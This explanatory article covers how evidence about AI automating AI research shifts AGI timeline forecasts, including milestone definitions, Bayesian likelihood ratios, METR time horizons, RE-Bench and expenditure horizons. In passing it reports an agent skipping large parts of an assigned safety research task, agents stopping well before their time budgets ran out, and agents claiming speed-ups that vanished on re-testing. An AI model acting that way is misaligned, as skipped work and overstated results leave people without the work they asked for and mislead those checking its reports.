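# How evidence about AI research automation changes forecasts of AGI, and how short-task and long-task results are weighed

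## What is being forecast, and what the evidence consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do almost everything people can do with their minds. Researchers have tried for decades to predict when it will arrive, at first by comparing computers with the human brain. In 2025 and 2026, many turned to narrower evidence of how well AI systems do AI research itself: writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next.

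What such an attempt produces is a timeline forecast, a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated milestone. People usually quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone as likely as not to have arrived. The median leaves out a great deal. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. Five years separate the first two dates and more than fifty separate the last two. (Lifland has since moved to much earlier dates.)

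With lopsided distributions like this one, subtracting one milestone's median date from another's can give a misleading estimate of the time between them. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group, gives medians for two milestones that are about three and a half years apart. Yet he expects the step from the first to the second to take only about 1.75 years if the first arrives before 2035. A made-up case shows how both can be true. Suppose the first milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in two years and otherwise arrives in twenty. Suppose also that the wait for the second is independent of this, with a 60% chance of being one year and a 40% chance of being twenty. The median wait is one year. But both quick outcomes happen together only 36% of the time, so the median date for the second milestone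 is 21 years away, nineteen years after the median for the first.

### The milestones

Two forecasts can disagree only if they concern the same event. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for machines able to take over every human occupation. These dates are 69 years apart, even though they should be close because occupations are made up of tasks.

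Precise wording matters most to people who think the event is near. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, argues in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that a change of definition can easily double or triple a median forecast that is only a few years out. Her own milestones start from a thought experiment about how far output would fall if every human were removed from a line of work. Farm output would fall by 100%, because ploughs and combine harvesters cannot farm by themselves. Removing the machines instead would probably cut yields by well over 90%, so machines can contribute enormously even where they produce nothing without people.

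Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point when AIs can first make any progress without people. At "parity", losing the AIs would slow the work more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", people only get in the way, as they now do in chess. In 2026 she thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy, because teams of AIs left alone would get stuck and stop making progress within weeks. She was not sure, and she pointed out that no company would test this by handing its research to AIs that could barely manage it.

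AI research parity is the parity condition applied to AI research at the leading company. Greenblatt phrases it as a choice between firing every human in the field and going back to the AI of 2020. People can still be very useful at that point. For example, the company has passed parity if losing its human researchers would cut the pace of research by 60% and losing its AIs would cut it by 80%.

Full automation of AI research is a stronger condition, and its threshold can be set at different levels. Cotra sets it at the point where the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than 25%, a figure she calls "pretty arbitrary". Greenblatt sets it at about 5%. The choice may matter less than it seems, at least on Greenblatt's numbers. In early 2026 he gave parity a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and full automation perhaps 26%. Someone who expects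 parity to speed up research will expect full automation soon afterwards. Cotra's larger multiples come from broader changes in definition, such as moving from AI research to the physical work of making chips and power plants.

The AI Futures Project uses different names. Its Automated Coder (AC) is, in effect, parity for coding alone. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AC as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. At that point, the company could still depend on people for research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments and interpreting their results.

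The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also has research taste. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone, with no human researchers, than have the best human researchers in the world without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, including work outside research. The definition doesn't cover physical work.

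"AGI" has no settled meaning in this literature. The AI Futures Project means TED-AI when it writes "AGI" on a chart, but elsewhere uses the term loosely for the whole set of milestones. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 already met this definition. Cotra was among those who disputed this, writing in Planned Obsolescence. People can therefore agree on every test result for a model and still disagree about whether AGI has already been reached.

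Anthropic prefers the phrase "powerful AI". In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt first had to make the company's prediction precise enough to be proved wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists other things people mean by "timelines", including the time until AI has taken over AI research and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

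### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Most of these forecasts give the date on which AI would reach the milestone if nobody deliberately slowed its development. Forecasters have not always been clear about this condition. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its documentation had implied its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its authors had assumed they did not. From then on, it forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. In November, Lifland and colleagues restated the condition as "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Greenblatt is less certain about the assumptions behind his own numbers. He says that they include ordinary regulation but "mostly? probably?" leave out aggressive policy responses, and that leaving out those aggressive responses may be a mistake.

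Assuming no slowdown can raise a forecast considerably. If a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that out, her overall probability for SAR by that date is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. A slowdown is a real possibility. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

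### Why AI research in particular

An AI that can do AI research speeds up the development of its successor, which may then be better at AI research again, whereas a better fruit-picking robot does nothing to speed up the development of the next one. Cotra says that at parity, the number of researchers working on AI would in effect go from thousands to millions. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that scientists have speculated for decades about machines that improve themselves. The leading companies now use AI systems in their research pipelines, which some observers read as a sign that full automation is coming.

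A strong result on research ability therefore suggests both that AI is closer to the milestone than the forecaster had thought and that the remaining progress will come faster, because AI is already helping with the research. Greenblatt makes both points and warns that forecasters who already assumed research would speed up as automation approached would be double counting if they shortened their timelines merely because the expected speed-up had appeared.

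The strength of the loop is much less clear. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) gives the sceptical case. Researchers need computer chips to test their ideas, so a company with unlimited AI labour would still have to wait for its experiments. The problems also get harder as the field advances. One researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year during a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, largely thanks to shared code libraries. That is loosely a 365-fold gain in productivity, and according to Wiblin the field needed such gains just to keep its pace roughly constant.

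AI research also involves many different tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, made a first attempt at listing them. Its list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, each task rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. AI does best at coding. Wiblin points out that as AI takes over the coding, staff spend less of their time on it, and the speed of research comes to depend on the other tasks.

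### Agents, benchmarks and two kinds of horizon

The systems under test are mostly agents. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, with little human help. It needs software around the model, called a scaffold, to run its commands, keep its notes, divide work among copies and check the results. The scaffold can make a large difference to how well the agent performs. When Greenblatt tried to automate small safety research projects, Claude Opus 4.5 kept skipping large parts of the task until he worked around this with better instructions and a better scaffold.

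A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way. Some benchmarks consist of short questions, while others have an agent work for hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines about forty benchmarks into one score per model. An agent benchmark scores a model and its scaffold together, so a low score may reflect a weak model or a scaffold that used a good model poorly. That is one reason to repeat a measurement with different scaffolds, as Nikola Jurkovic of METR did in February 2026 with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI.

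"Horizon" can mean either the time budget an agent is given or the time a skilled person would need for the task. RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research engineering, compares agents and human experts under fixed time budgets. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

If an engineer needs ten hours to write a piece of software and an agent finishes it in twenty minutes, the job still counts as a ten-hour task. An agent with a ten-hour time horizon may therefore never have run for ten hours. An agent that runs for a day may still fail at a task that would take an engineer a few hours.

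Agent time and human time are easy to confuse because the numbers often look alike. Wiblin mentions apps that Claude built over 10 or 20 hours of independent work, which is the agent's time. He also reports that the best models often complete tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. The people METR times are new to the code, and Wiblin thinks it plausible that someone who knew it well would need as little as a tenth of the time in some cases. Agents can run fast or in many copies, so money is often a more natural limit for them than hours. When Greenblatt estimates horizons on large software projects, he lets the agent spend roughly what a human would cost for the same work.

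### Four kinds of evidence

Forecasters draw on four main kinds of evidence about AI research automation:

- Scores at fixed time budgets show how well agents do on a research task in, say, two hours or thirty-two, beside human experts with the same time.
- Time horizons show how long a task, in human hours, AI can complete at a given success rate, and how fast that length is growing.
- Measured speed-ups, or uplift, show how much more researchers and engineers get done with AI than without it, according to controlled trials or their own estimates.
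- Records from inside AI companies show what AI does in daily work, such as the share of the code it writes or the length of the jobs it finishes.

Forecasters sometimes also use revenue as a rough sign of usefulness. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, called METR's horizon trend the best single piece of evidence in December 2025, but said he would much rather extrapolate uplift "if only we had the data", because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, while a tenfold speed-up of every engineer is easier to interpret. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was giving uplift the most weight, even though its uplift estimates rested partly on surveys in which staff may well have overrated the help they were getting.

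Evidence from ordinary work bears more directly on the milestones than benchmark scores do. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the benchmark trends imply, because real work is messier than test tasks. But outsiders can see only what a company chooses to release. METR's evaluators had unusually deep access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Lifland and colleagues still cite that report as the biggest single reason they moved their forecast to earlier dates, so the largest recent change in their forecast rests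 partly on evidence the public cannot examine.

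## How one result changes a probability

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is easiest to use with odds: the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 15% probability means odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.18. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds express what the forecaster believed before she saw the result. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that result if her hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the hypothesis is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and a new model gets a high score on a research test. She thinks such a score had a 60% chance if the hypothesis is true and a 30% chance if it is false, so the ratio is 2. Her odds double from 0.18 to 0.35,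 and her probability rises from 15% to 26%.

The change in percentage points depends on the forecaster's starting probability as well as the likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises a probability of 2% to about 4%, and one of 50% to about 67%. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

It is easy to forget the bottom half of the ratio, which is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. For example, some researchers at AI companies expect an Automated Coder soon, and the AI Futures Project counts this as some evidence that one will arrive early. If nobody at the companies thought it possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. But the project gives these predictions little weight, since many other researchers expect later dates. Some people building AI would probably be optimistic even if the Automated Coder were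 a long way off, so the ratio can't be far above 1.

### Greenblatt's update of April 2026

In April 2026, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that he had raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to "perhaps 26%". This is the same change as in the example above, so all the evidence that changed his mind had a combined likelihood ratio of about 2. Comparing the old 15% with his 30% for AI research parity would give a misleading ratio of 2.4, because parity is a weaker milestone than full automation.

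Greenblatt published rounded probabilities rather than a ratio, so any ratio calculated from them is imprecise. If each figure could be off by two percentage points, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.6. He also calls his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". In the week before he published, he moved somewhat towards later dates just by thinking more about the question. Bayes' rule describes how to respond to new evidence, so it doesn't cover this kind of change.

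The ratio of 2 is a net figure. New models had beaten Greenblatt's expectations twice in a row, agents had finished very large software projects whose results were easy to check, and he expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026. He also thought that AI judgement was still poor in many areas and was improving much more slowly than other skills, which lowered the ratio. Multiplying separate ratios for each item would overstate the total, because the items overlap.

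The measured trend accounts for only part of the change. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's update of early 2026, a reader calculated that METR's latest figures implied AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% success only about six months earlier than Greenblatt had assumed in 2025, yet Greenblatt's median for full automation had moved about two years earlier. Greenblatt replied that he now also expected faster progress, more help from AI with research, and an earlier start to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last.

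### Only the surprising part counts

A model that matches the trend a forecaster already expected should hardly change her probability that AI research will be automated by 2028, because she would have thought that result about as likely either way. If she puts the chance of the result at 50% with automation by 2028 and 45% without it, the ratio is 1.1, which raises her probability of automation from 15% to 16%.

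A series of results can leave a question open in the same way. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four growth curves fit METR's task data equally well, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is close to 1 on the data so far. But their forecasts differ. The 95% interval for reaching a time horizon of 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033 with steady exponential growth, and July 2028 to March 2032 with one of the accelerating curves.

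Even a real surprise may be partly luck, because some models are bigger jumps than others. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 did much better than Greenblatt expected, but he didn't think this alone was reason to change his forecast much. He took more notice when Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again.

Writing the expectations down beforehand also helps. On 14 January, Cotra published forecasts for 2026. A month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative.

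In late 2025, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research about how different outcomes in 2026 would change his forecast. He gave Anthropic's "powerful AI" a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027. He would raise that to about 15% if, by June 2026, AI was making research engineers three times as fast and usually finishing multi-week tasks inside AI companies. That increase implies a likelihood ratio of almost 3, but he would still think powerful AI probably wouldn't arrive by early 2027. If 2026 went roughly as he expected, he would shift his forecast to slightly later dates.

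A forecaster can expect that she will probably move to later dates and still have no reason to move now, because she also sees some chance of a large move towards earlier dates. Her present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after the evidence comes in, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This is known as conservation of expected evidence. Suppose she gives a 15% probability to AGI by a given date and sees an 80% chance of a quiet year that would lower it to 13%. She must then think the other 20% of cases would raise it to 23% on average. So even an unsurprising year can move a forecast a little, because it rules out the results that would have raised the probability.

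An expected result can also make a forecaster surer of a date without changing it much. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project reported that its dates were only slightly earlier but that it felt somewhat more confident because of better modelling and evidence. It had earlier told a reader that data pointing to later dates might instead make it less confident, since the probability would then be spread over more years.

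The likelihood ratio applies to what the forecaster saw, which may be only a report of the fact she cares about. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a document in which Anthropic seemed to claim a fourfold gain in productivity from its model Mythos Preview. If Greenblatt believed that the model was as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast, his median for an Automated Coder would go from four years away to about 1.3 years. But he had seen only a survey result with almost no published detail, and his best guess was a factor of about 1.55. Staff whose true gain was 1.55 might well have given answers averaging 4, so the survey changed his forecast far less than a confirmed fourfold gain would have.

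### One result, two directions

METR's 2025 paper on time horizons found that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years, and possibly faster since 2024. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues that this is mainly evidence against the most aggressive AGI forecasts, although many readers took it as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. On the long-run trend, AI would need about five more years to complete even half of a set of tidy, month-long software tasks.

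Greenblatt disagreed in the comments. He argued that if a result putting month-long tasks twenty years away would have moved someone's AGI forecast later, then the actual result of five years, or perhaps 2.5, must move it earlier. He added that the paper would have moved his own forecast later if his median had been 2027.

Lifland made the same point with probabilities. Kokotajlo had given AGI by 2027 a 50% chance, and Lifland thought he was right to lower that a bit after the paper. Lifland's own estimate stayed at about 20–25%, and he thought people at 10% or less should probably raise theirs.

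Two forecasters can assign different likelihood ratios to the same result without breaking Bayes' rule. How likely each thinks METR's trend would be if AGI arrived by 2027 depends on how they think AGI would come about, and forecasters differ on that.

Suppose AI progress could be very fast, steady or slow, and the chance of AGI by 2027 is 80% if progress is very fast, 20% if it is steady and zero if it is slow. Suppose also that METR's result is three times as likely if progress is steady as it is in either of the other cases. Each forecaster then triples the probability she gave to steady progress and rescales all three probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

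| Forecaster | Very fast | Steady | Slow | AGI by 2027, before | AGI by 2027, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 45% |
| Beth | 10% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Carla | 0% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 15% |

Anna's weights become 50%, 25% and 25%, which gives her a probability of 0.5 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%, or 45%. Her probability falls because nearly all of her earlier 50% rested on very fast progress. Carla never believed in very fast progress, so she loses some of her weight on slow progress instead, and her probability rises. METR's result moves them in opposite directions even though they agree completely about what it means.

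Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, wrote in a comment at Transformer, a publication about AI, that the proper update from METR's graph is zero. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes his view that the graph "contains far too many compounding errors to excuse". An update of zero implies a likelihood ratio of 1, so to be consistent, Witkin would also have to ignore a graph that showed no progress at all. This is a strong claim, because measurement errors normally bring a likelihood ratio closer to 1 without making it equal to 1.

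### When fast progress fails to appear

Early in 2025, Greenblatt saw a reasonable case for very fast progress that year. Companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the scores. If this had gone very well, he thought, METR's 50% time horizon might have reached eight hours by the time OpenAI released GPT-5 that August.

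In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run. Progress had been somewhat faster than before, but with no very large jump. He cut his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and judged timelines of under three years to be roughly half as likely as he had thought.

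The move from 25% to 15% implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.53. Not seeing a result counts against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis made that result likely. Suppose a very large jump by August had a 50% chance if full automation was coming by 2029 and a 5% chance if it wasn't. The chances of seeing no jump are then 50% and 95%, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.53.

Greenblatt said the missing jump mattered so much for 2029 because AI would probably first have to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. The length of tasks AI can complete would have to double every 96 days to reach that point, and he gave it about a 25% chance. Even then, he expected full automation of research engineering to take substantially more than another year, and research itself would still have to be automated after that.

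His probability for the start of 2033 fell much less, from 50% to 45%, which multiplied the odds by about 0.8. The trend had continued at a fairly quick pace, so he was more confident in extrapolating it, which raised his probability of automation by 2033. But he judged that the loss of the very fast scenarios outweighed this.

One reader wondered whether Greenblatt was making too much of GPT-5. OpenAI might have built the model to be cheap to run, in which case a modest improvement would have been likely even if progress was fast. Greenblatt replied on the Redwood Research blog that most of his update came from 2025 as a whole, and that GPT-5's release had only prompted him to write it up.

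The April 2026 increase almost exactly cancelled this cut. Greenblatt's probability went from 25% to 15% and back to 26% for effectively the same date. The cut multiplied the odds by 0.53 and the increase multiplied them by 2, for a combined factor of 1.06.

### Counting an expected speed-up twice

A numerical example helps explain Greenblatt's warning against double counting. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to reach a certain level of skill in 2028. She thinks full automation would then be six years away at the old pace of research, but she expects AI at that level to double the pace, so she allows three years. Her date for full automation is 2031.

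Now suppose AI reaches that level in 2027, a year earlier than she expected, and research does go twice as fast. Her date should then move up a year, to 2030. She shouldn't also halve the remaining three years, because they already assume the doubled pace. But if the pace had tripled, which she didn't expect, six years of work would take two, and her date would be 2029.

Forecasters have to separate evidence that AI is further along than they thought from evidence that it will improve faster from a given point. Greenblatt writes for Redwood Research that the hypothetical fourfold gain at Anthropic would move his forecast earlier almost entirely because he would think AI was further along than he had realised.

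### Subtracting median dates

Evidence often concerns one milestone when the reader cares about a later one. It is tempting to take the new date for the earlier milestone and add the gap between the two medians. But with long tails of slow outcomes, that gap overstates the median wait:

median(B) − median(A) > median(B − A)

where A and B are the dates of the earlier and the later milestone.

Long tails explain only part of the difference between Greenblatt's 3.5-year gap from AI research parity to TED-AI and his median wait of 1.75 years. The shorter figure is conditional on parity arriving before 2035, so it leaves out the cases in which parity takes much longer. Greenblatt thinks the remaining steps tend to be slower in those cases too. In the comments on his Redwood Research post, he says that shorter timelines to TED-AI go with faster progress towards the end.

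Greenblatt's median for parity was early 2031. If parity arrived then, adding 3.5 years would put TED-AI in the second half of 2034, whereas the conditional estimate is roughly the end of 2032. If parity came in mid-2028, he would expect a shorter wait.

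## One research task at two, eight and thirty-two hours

An AI agent can look better or worse than a human researcher depending on how long each has to work. The best-known demonstration is RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that METR released in November 2024. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agent.

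Agents were already beating experts at research engineering, but only on short time budgets. This result could move forecasts of automated AI research earlier, though most research projects take weeks or months. How much forecasts should change depends on why the agents fell behind on longer budgets.

### The tasks and the scores

RE-Bench has seven open-ended tasks. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes the set as a measure of "a single day of machine learning engineering work".

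In one task, the participant has to find the best design for a language model that would take too much computation to train during the task. According to METR's description, training the model would take 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations, and no experiment may use more than 10^16, a fiftieth as much. Within that limit, the participant can train small models, look for a pattern and extrapolate it to the large one. The participant then submits the large model's width, its number of training steps and a prediction of its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. METR had already trained full-size models with many settings, so it can estimate the true loss of the chosen design. The score combines that loss with the error in the prediction.

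Raw scores from different tasks have different units, so Wijk and colleagues put them on a common scale:

normalised score = (score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

The starting score is the score of the working but poor solution that every participant receives, and the reference score is that of a strong solution prepared in advance. In the design task these are 0.24 and 0.84, so a raw score of 0.54 becomes 0.5 on the common scale. In another task, participants try to make code for a graphics chip run faster, and the raw score is the logarithm of the running time. The starting code takes 4.76 milliseconds and the reference code takes 1.6, so each halving of the time adds 0.64 on the common scale. A participant who beats the reference solution scores above 1.

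Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. Of these attempts, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that the experts could use AI models for help, so this was not a comparison with people working without AI.

The factor of four at two hours needs care because it can be very sensitive to small changes in the experts' average. A score of zero means no improvement on the starting solution, and someone who has spent most of two hours reading unfamiliar code will still score close to zero. If the experts averaged 0.1 and the agents 0.4, the ratio would be 4, but it would fall to 2 if the experts averaged 0.2.

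The experts' two-hour scores also come from partway through eight-hour attempts. An expert who knew she had only two hours might have tried for a quick improvement first. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure agents, notes that people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, though it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

### Thirty-two hours without a long run

The 32-hour comparison uses a method called best-of-k, which works like this:

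1. Run an agent k separate times on the same task. Each run begins from the starting solution and carries nothing over from the others.
2. Score the solution from each run.
3. Keep the highest score and throw away the rest.
4. Average that highest score over many possible sets of k runs, so that one lucky set doesn't decide the result.

The total budget is k times the length of a run. Sixteen two-hour runs use 32 hours, and so do four eight-hour runs.

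If an agent's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the best of four runs will average about 0.51, the best of 16 about 0.65 and the best of 64 about 0.77. Each fourfold increase in runs adds less than the one before. Picking the best run helps more the more widely scores vary, and it doesn't help at all if every run gets the same score.

Every human attempt in RE-Bench lasted eight hours, so the experts' 32-hour score is the best result from four people who each worked for eight hours. A single expert with four days might have done much better, by using the first day's results to plan the second, or might have run out of useful ideas. RE-Bench directly measures how much people gain from working longer only up to eight hours. Beyond that, the experts' scores rise because some of them did much better than others, and four experts with different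 backgrounds may well try a wider range of ideas than many copies of one model.

Best-of-k also needs a reliable way to pick the best attempt. Most RE-Bench tasks let the agent see its score as it works, so a scaffold could run the attempts one after another and submit the best. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, a post by METR staff on joelbkr's blog, makes this point. In that setting, best-of-k is a fair way to use an agent. Sixteen runs are worth much less if nobody can tell which result is best without further research.

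### Why the agents fell behind

One explanation is that the agents of 2024 tried many quick ideas and didn't build on them. joelbkr reports that a single agent run's score on RE-Bench levels off as the hours pass, but that the best score kept rising as METR added fresh runs. METR's staff had expected those gains to level off too, because the tasks seemed far too hard for those models, but the plotted line stayed straight as they collected more data. If starting a new run helps more than continuing an old one, the agent is learning little from its earlier work.

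Two METR researchers turned this idea into a simple model. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A human can reach all of them. An agent picks faster but can reach only a fraction λ, the ones near the ground. If H and A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and h and a are the rates at which they find apples, then

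apples left = λe^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)e^(−hH)

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only humans can reach.

Suppose the agent can reach half the apples and finds them ten times as fast as a human does, with a = 1 and h = 0.1 for each $1,000 spent. The agent picks 32% of all the apples for the first $1,000 and reaches 43% after the second, but it can never pass 50%. A human picks about 10% for the first $1,000 but overtakes the agent at around $6,900. Someone who can pay for both should switch from the agent to a human much earlier, at about $2,200, because after that a human picks more of the remaining apples per dollar.

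On this explanation, a company can't replace a month of a researcher's work with a thousand short agent runs. Each new model can make slightly harder improvements than the last, but it stalls once it has made them, so progress comes in one-time jumps. The date of full automation then depends on how quickly the limit on what models can improve rises. Cunningham and Shetty don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration, which would occur if each doubling of an agent's time horizon led to more than one further doubling in the next generation. Their estimate of the current limit is rough. In one passage they write that agents of March 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as about a week of professional work, and in another, about a month.

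The RE-Bench data are better evidence for falling returns than for a fixed ceiling. The best score kept rising with more runs, which doesn't fit a ceiling especially well. But if each doubling of the budget adds the same amount to the score, returns are still falling steeply.

Another explanation is that the experts needed time to learn an unfamiliar codebase, which an agent can read in minutes. A contributor to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, told METR that his first record took about 70 hours, most of them spent learning the code and the submission process. His latest took about ten minutes, though he called that one unrepresentative. If learning time explains why the experts overtook the agents, agents would have a much smaller early lead over a company's own staff, who already know the code. The experts' rapid gains between two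 and eight hours would also come partly from learning the code, which they only have to do once. Forecasters should then put less weight on both the agents' early lead and the experts' later one.

The tasks may also reward quick trials. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent experiment for about two days on code that trains a small language model. Cunningham and Shetty report that it tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a gain of roughly 11%. It could try so many because each trial took about five minutes. Cunningham and Shetty expect pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, to be hard for agents because a change that only helps very large models can't be checked in five minutes. If fast feedback explains the agents' success on RE-Bench, a forecaster could expect early automation of the parts of research with fast feedback,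 but should infer little about the rest.

All three explanations could be partly right. RE-Bench can't separate them, because its experts started without knowing the code and its tasks give feedback within hours. A better test would include people who already know the code and tasks that take longer to give feedback.

### Later models and larger budgets

RE-Bench has little room left to show further improvement when runs are scored as pass or fail. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists success rates from METR's published logs, which score runs this way. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the strongest models when METR released the benchmark, passed 1% of the time. Later models passed more often, with rates of 19% for o3, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-5.2, at 35%, and GPT-5.3-Codex, at 25%, both passed less often than the older GPT-5.

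These rates don't show whether experts still lead at 32 hours, because they measure only how often a model reaches a fixed threshold. A model that nearly always reaches it might still gain less than people do from a larger time budget.

On other benchmarks, newer agents often don't use all the time they are given. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours on one graphics chip to improve a language model, but joelbkr reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average. Longer runs tended to score higher. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a test of seven models on long AI research tasks, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 averaged 66 and 70 minutes per task and probably often stopped before their time ran out. An agent's score can therefore level off because the agent stops early, even if it could have improved the result with more work.

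Unequal budgets can also distort comparisons between agents and people. On OpenAI's PaperBench, where participants reproduce published papers, human PhDs scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. Giving agents less time made some sense in April 2025, according to joelbkr, because agents then stopped improving after a few hours. By April 2026, joelbkr expected that newer agents could make good use of a much larger budget.

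An agent that runs for days may spend very little of that time reasoning. In *Athanor* (2026), agents worked for four days on research into post-training, the later stages of training a language model. They spent 3.6% of their working time reasoning and 87% waiting for jobs to finish. The campaign cost about $11,800, of which 9% went on running the agents and almost all the rest on chips for the experiments. A model that reasoned twice as fast would therefore have saved little time, though choosing better experiments might have shortened the work.

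### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed comparing agents and people by money spent instead of hours. An agent's "expenditure horizon" on a task is the budget at which the agent and a human make equal progress. The agent gives better value below that budget and the human above it. In the apple-picking example, the horizon was $6,900, where the curves crossed. The budget should include the cost of experiments as well as wages or the fees for running a model.

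METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the fastest training time wins. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. By April 2026, four recent records were credited to AI agents, as METR noted in an earlier post.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They estimated 142 hours of work for a total gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record. Its estimates were lower than the contributors', so METR scaled them up and arrived at about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

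METR then started six agent runs from record 78, each with up to $10,000 and five days. The scaffold prompted the agents to continue whenever they began to stop early. Afterwards, METR re-ran the solutions that the agents claimed were progress, because training times vary by chance and an agent that tests hundreds of variants will find some that look faster just by luck.

The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared on re-testing, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four runs had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, with a final gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. Unlike the older models, the newer ones kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, so the plateau on this task came at much higher spending than before. Returns were still diminishing, since each doubling of spending brought roughly the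 same gain.

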